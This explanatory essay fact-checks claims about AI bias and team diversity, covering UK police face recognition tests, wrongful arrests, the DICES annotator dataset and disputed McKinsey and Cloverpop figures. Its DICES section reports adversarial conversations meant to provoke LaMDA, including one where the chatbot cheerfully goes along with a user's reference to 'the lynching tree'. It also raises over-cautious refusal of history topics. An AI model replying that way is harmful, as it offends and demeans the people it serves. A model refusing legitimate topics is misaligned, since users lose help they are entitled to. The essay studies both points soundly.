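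Two British tests compare an old product with its replacement. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, covers the Cognitec algorithm that police forces used to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the same test on the algorithm the government had bought as a replacement. The table gives the share of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the database, and how often each system found people who were. The two companies use different scales for their thresholds.

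| | Cognitec at 0.80 | Cognitec at 0.85 | Cognitec at 0.90 | Idemia at 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Person correctly found | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% | 100% |

The improvement from the left-hand column to the right-hand one is far more than 5 per cent, so Duke's figure is wrong for the best available technology. The test was fairly easy, since most of its pictures were sharper than the security footage that police often have to use, but it used the same pictures for both products.

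She was closer to the truth for people whom the police might search for. Police were still using the older algorithm when the results came out in December 2025. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that police had version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts police use at around 25,000 searches a month.

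Police chiefs also chose the threshold for a match. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, they raised it to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. The authorities would not disclose the current setting, but the Home Office said the system found the right person, if present, in over 99 per cent of searches. By the laboratory's figures, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, false matches occurred in 38.5 per cent of searches for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women.

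The algorithm's developers did not control any of these decisions. A more diverse team at Cognitec might have produced a fairer version 5.5, but the police could also have installed a newer version, bought another product or kept the higher threshold.

Tests of cameras that scan passers-by in the street have had less consistent results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups or sexes at a threshold some police forces had used, but significant differences in false alerts at a slightly lower one. In a separate test with 188 actors, Cambridge academics found that Essex police's cameras were more likely to identify Black people correctly than other people, and that false matches were extremely rare, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex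 police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. A Black person on a watchlist was therefore more likely to be caught than a white person on the same list, which is unfair in a different way from misidentifying someone.

### From a false match to a cell

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody for a theft he had nothing to do with, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

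Duke calls bias a safety problem because of harms like this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, another of those arrested, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

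Williams and Woodruff were jailed only after police officers accepted a false match and acted on it. In Woodruff's case, the officers could have seen the mistake by looking at the footage. Unequal error rates still matter, because they determine who is most exposed to careless police work. The choice of whom to search for also matters. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that the mix of people in the pictures police submit can affect who turns up in the results more than the algorithm's own bias does.

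### Annotators' judgements of safety

In face recognition, two photographs either show the same person or do not. There is often no such right answer when annotators judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe, so their backgrounds can matter more. Duke explicitly asks for diversity among these annotators.

The *DICES Dataset* (2023) was designed to show how such judgements vary. In one part of it, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations on 16 aspects of safety. Companies commonly use only a few annotators per conversation, too few to tell differences between groups from differences between individuals. According to *GRASP* (2023), a paper on measuring disagreement between groups, the organisers aimed for roughly equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. In the conversations, people were trying to provoke LaMDA, the Google model whose bias tests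 Duke worked on.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses the ratings of 104 people, which could differ widely between groups. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70 per cent called this exchange unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 white annotators. Women were slightly more likely than men to call it unsafe (61 against 55 per cent), and people from Generation X or older were more likely to do so than those from Generation Z (67 against 55 per cent).

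The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is not typical of all 350 conversations. With so few annotators, the true difference between Black and white annotators could be anywhere from about 7 to 61 percentage points, and the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance. Still, the racial gap is large, and the history of lynching offers an obvious reason for it.

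Such a gap can change what a model learns. Suppose a company labels the exchange by a majority vote of three annotators. At the rates above, three white annotators would label it unsafe about 30 per cent of the time, and three Black annotators about 78 per cent. With one Black and two white annotators, the figure is 45 per cent. Including one Black annotator raises the figure, but the other two can still outvote her. A company that recruits a varied group and then keeps only the majority label loses much of the information that the variety provides.

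These ratings are better evidence for Duke's claim about detection than anything in the Cowgill experiment, but they do not prove that the annotators who call more conversations unsafe are right. A model trained to avoid every mention of lynching would be of little use to a pupil studying American history, so somebody has to decide whether a disagreement reveals a missed insult or too much caution.

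In the 2022 paper on LaMDA, Duke and her co-authors acknowledged that the model's raters did not fully reflect its users, and that raters aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Broader recruitment would address that, but it would not change who writes the annotators' guidelines. For DICES, in-house safety experts wrote them.

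## Figures on who builds AI and how diverse teams perform

### Who is on the teams

Duke told The Record that development teams are "literally 90% white men". The survey that Carter quoted when Diverse AI launched suggests a much lower share. For *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), the management consultancy McKinsey surveyed 744 people whose organisations used AI. On average, they reported that women made up 27 per cent of the staff developing AI, and racial or ethnic minorities 25 per cent. Twenty-nine per cent said their organisation had no minority employees on this work.

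The survey gives no figure for white men, but its other figures limit how large their share can be. If 73 per cent of staff are men and 25 per cent of all staff belong to minorities, men from the ethnic majority make up between 48 and 73 per cent, depending on how many minority staff are women. The share of white men must be lower, because the survey covered every region, and the majority in China or India is not white. These figures are averages of what respondents reported, so some teams may well fit Duke's description, particularly in organisations with no minority staff.

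Her other figure, 70 per cent men to 30 per cent women, is much closer. UNESCO puts women at 26 per cent of the AI workforce worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *Tech’s diversity crisis is baking bias into AI systems*. For Europe, McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* used LinkedIn profiles from 2025 and found that women held 33 per cent of jobs in AI, data and analytics, up from 30 per cent in 2023. But they held only 17 per cent of jobs in software engineering and architecture, which account for two-thirds of the technical workforce. AI products need software engineers too, so the teams that build them could easily have a smaller share of women than the AI figure suggests. Across all technical jobs in Europe, women's share fell from 22 to 19 per cent in those two years.

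The ethnicity figures are for the United States. Eco-Business cites a 2022 Georgetown University analysis of census data, in which Black workers held about 8 per cent of technical AI jobs and nearly 12 per cent of all jobs. Hispanic workers held about 9 per cent of the AI jobs and more than 18 per cent of all jobs.

People of Asian descent make up a large part of the technical staff at American companies, so not everybody else is white. In an interview study by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, one participant described the industry's leaders as "predominantly white and Asian male people". In the Cowgill experiment, East Asian and Indian engineers far outnumbered white ones. The evidence therefore supports Duke's account of who is missing from AI teams better than her account of who is on them. A team of Chinese, Indian and white men, for example, would not match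 her description, but it would still have no women and no Black people.

All these figures cover whole occupations, or organisations that merely use AI. The teams behind the best-known models could be more or less mixed.

### Why women leave, and what companies have changed

Duke told European Business Magazine that women drop out because they feel stifled and unsupported, and she blames the industry's culture. To study why people leave, Partnership on AI interviewed women and members of minorities on AI teams, as well as managers and staff who worked on diversity. People left, or planned to, mainly because of a toxic atmosphere, prejudice or a lack of room to grow. One woman said it took her manager three meetings to realise how sexist a business partner was. The partner had said, for example, that women were better at planning dinners. Another participant said colleagues on an earlier team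 took credit for her work.

These accounts fit Duke's. But the study was designed to explain why women and minorities leave, so it cannot show how much more often such experiences drive them out than they drive out white men. Some of the complaints, such as burnout and constant competition, might make anyone resign. Participants also said a good manager could make a team worth staying on.

Larger surveys have had similar results. Oliver Wyman's *AI Will Reward Businesses That Prioritise Women in Tech* describes a 2025 survey of more than 500 women in British technology, and concludes that women leave because their talent goes unnoticed, not to look after their families. In McKinsey's survey of women in technology, 49 per cent had experienced sexism or bias in the past year, and 82 per cent said they had to prove themselves more than men. Euronews (2026) reported that workplace culture was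 the main reason women left, though McKinsey's percentages measure how common bad treatment is, not why people resigned.

How companies treat the women who stay also matters to Duke's argument. One woman told McKinsey, "If I speak up too often, I'm labeled difficult." Someone in her position might notice that a dataset leaves people out and keep quiet, and the product would then have the same fault even though the team was more diverse.

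Eco-Business reports that the Trump administration closed diversity offices in the US federal government and banned federal contractors from using affirmative action in hiring, and that large companies including Goldman Sachs and PepsiCo halted or cut back their diversity programmes. In Europe, many senior leaders told McKinsey that gender balance had become a lower priority for most organisations.

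It is hard to say how much the retreat will matter. Many companies had already told McKinsey that their diversity programmes brought no lasting results. Participants in the Partnership on AI study generally thought deliberate recruitment efforts worked, but few were confident about diversity training.

### Where the 66, 87 and 39 per cent come from

Duke told Martechvibe that diverse teams and leadership raise creativity by 66 per cent, problem solving by 87 per cent and profitability by 39 per cent. She said research had proven this, but named no source.

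The 87 per cent figure probably comes from Cloverpop, a company that sells software for making business decisions. Its *Hacking Diversity Inclusive Decision Making* analyses 566 decisions that 184 teams made on the company's platform between 2015 and 2017, about matters such as hiring and project plans. The person in charge of each decision described it and asked for the team's views. If that person then changed their mind, Cloverpop counted the decision as better.

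This happened in 58 per cent of decisions by all-male teams and 73 per cent of those by teams with at least one man and one woman. For mixed teams that also spanned at least two continents, the rate was 87 per cent, based on just 69 decisions. That is 29 percentage points higher than for all-male teams. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* points out that people often quote the 87 per cent as a comparison between diverse and other teams, when it compares a team's decision with an individual's.

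It does not measure problem solving either. A manager who changes her mind may replace a good plan with a worse one. Cloverpop presumed that the change was an improvement because its software asks for clear goals and several options. Cloverpop also asked the people in charge, two or three months later, whether the results had met their expectations. Mixed teams were 13 per cent more likely than all-male teams to fall short when they carried out a decision.

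Cloverpop itself helped inflate its findings. In its press release, Cloverpop (2017) said that mixed teams "make 25 percent better decisions" than all-male ones. That figure seems to be the ratio of 73 to 58, which compares how often managers changed their minds rather than how good the decisions were.

The 66 per cent rise in creativity has no identifiable source. The number appears in two studies, but neither measured creativity. In the Cloverpop study, it is the share of decisions across all teams, including all-male ones, in which the person in charge changed their mind. McKinsey's *Diversity Matters Even More* (2023) reports that companies in the bottom quarter for both women and ethnic minorities on their executive teams were 66 per cent less likely to outperform financially. A consultancy's web page, *diversity alone won’t drive better decisions*, lists McKinsey's 66 per cent alongside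 the 87 and 39 per cent figures. Duke may have taken all three from a similar list, with "creativity" attached to the wrong number at some point.

The 39 per cent matches the main result of the same McKinsey report, which covers 1,265 companies in 23 countries. Companies in the top quarter for the share of women on their executive teams were 39 per cent more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have profitability above the median for their industry and region. The result for ethnic diversity, based on 590 companies, was also 39 per cent.

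This is a difference in likelihood and doesn't measure how much more money the companies made. For example, using invented numbers, if 45 in every 100 companies in the bottom quarter beat the median, about 63 in every 100 in the top quarter would, and some of them might beat it only slightly. The figure also concerns senior executives, who rarely choose training data or test a model.

### The dispute over McKinsey's results

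McKinsey published earlier versions of this study in 2015, 2018 and 2020. In *McKinsey’s Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, Green and Hand (2024) tried to reproduce the results on race and ethnicity. McKinsey would not give them its data or the names of its companies, so they applied its method to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Like McKinsey in 2015, they judged each executive's ethnicity from photographs and names, which will have produced some mistakes.

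In 2015 McKinsey reported that 61 per cent of American companies in the top quarter for ethnic diversity outperformed, compared with 41 per cent in the bottom quarter. Green and Hand found 54.0 and 51.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also tried five other financial measures and several variations of the test. Of 40 results, 37 showed no clear relationship, one was positive and two were negative.

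They had a second objection, which would apply even if their numbers had matched McKinsey's. McKinsey measured profits over several years but diversity only at the end of that period. The 2023 report does the same, with profits from 2017 to 2021 and diversity in 2022. A profitable company may have more time and money to spend on diversity.

Green and Hand later reversed the order in a study with Sekou Bermiss of the University of North Carolina, measuring the diversity of S&P 500 executives first and company performance afterwards. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?*, they measured diversity in five different years between 2011 and 2022 and compared it with each company's results in the following financial year. In 270 statistical tests, ethnic diversity predicted performance just under 5 per cent of the time, about as often as chance would.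 The results for women were similar.

McKinsey told Chicago Booth that it had reviewed its research, stood by the findings, and had always been clear that they showed correlation, not causation. But Vivian Hunt, who co-wrote all four studies, said in 2018 that leading companies pursued diversity because it was "driving real business results". Duke's phrase, a 39 per cent "increase in profitability", also implies causation.

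McKinsey has also reported a link for AI teams, which is closer to Duke's subject. In the 2022 survey, organisations where women made up at least a quarter of AI developers were 3.2 times as likely as others to be "high performers", meaning that at least 20 per cent of their operating profit came from using AI. Those where ethnic minorities made up at least a quarter were more than twice as likely. Only about 8 per cent of respondents worked at high performers, so the comparison depends on few organisations. High performers also spent far more on AI and recruited from more places, including programmes aimed at diversity. Their success may have led to mixed teams as easily as mixed teams led to their success.

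### What hundreds of team studies found

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence on performance in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*. They searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because of the result it gives.

They measured the relationship as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Zero means that knowing how diverse a team is doesn't help to predict how well it does. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that goes along with diversity. The table also translates each correlation into a simple bet: pick two teams at random, and ask how often the more diverse one does better. (The last column assumes that diversity and performance both follow a bell curve.)

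| Kind of diversity | Examples | Correlation | Share of differences in performance | More diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Sex, age, ethnicity, nationality | 0.014 | 0.02% | 50.4% of the time |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 | 0.04% | 50.6% of the time |
| Job-related | Department, length of service | 0.042 | 0.18% | 51.3% of the time |

All three relationships are positive but too small to matter in practice. Within demographic diversity, Wallrich and colleagues found a tiny positive relationship for sex and no clear one for race or ethnicity, which accounted for only 9 per cent of the demographic results. The demographic average may be slightly too high, because studies that found significant negative relationships seem to have been less likely to be published.

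Results vary widely around the averages. For demographic diversity, 80 per cent of the underlying correlations probably lie between about −0.18 and 0.21, so a mixed team may do noticeably better or worse depending on the setting. Research and development teams, which most resemble those that build AI, benefited more from diversity overall, with a correlation of 0.058. But demographic diversity, the kind Duke mostly talks about, was no more useful in creative or complex work.

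The relationship between team diversity and performance was more positive in countries where people defer less to authority, which is relevant to the women who keep quiet. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that a team has to spread authority among its members before different views can emerge.

### Why performance is the wrong measure

These results undermine Duke's business claim, but they have little bearing on her main claim, that diverse teams notice harm to particular groups. Average measures can miss such harm. Suppose a product fails 2 per cent of its users. A team could halve that failure rate by fixing the most common faults and still leave the product useless to a group that makes up 1 per cent of users.

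Leaving a fault in place can even improve measured performance. The face recognition software that British police used produced more leads at its more biased setting. A development team that delays a launch to check for rare faults may look slow to its managers, and the harm it prevents will not appear in the accounts.

For the same reason, the meta-analysis cannot refute the claim about detection. It covers studies of sales, productivity, managers' ratings and similar measures, which are weak evidence of whether a team would have spotted a slur in a list of labels.

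Without the three percentages, Duke loses a way of persuading executives who care mainly about profit. A promise of 39 per cent more profit, if it were true, would be a strong reply to the companies she described to The Record, which see no value in paying for diverse datasets. But relying on it is risky, and Bermiss asked Chicago Booth what happens to a company's support for diversity if it hires to improve its margins and they do not improve.
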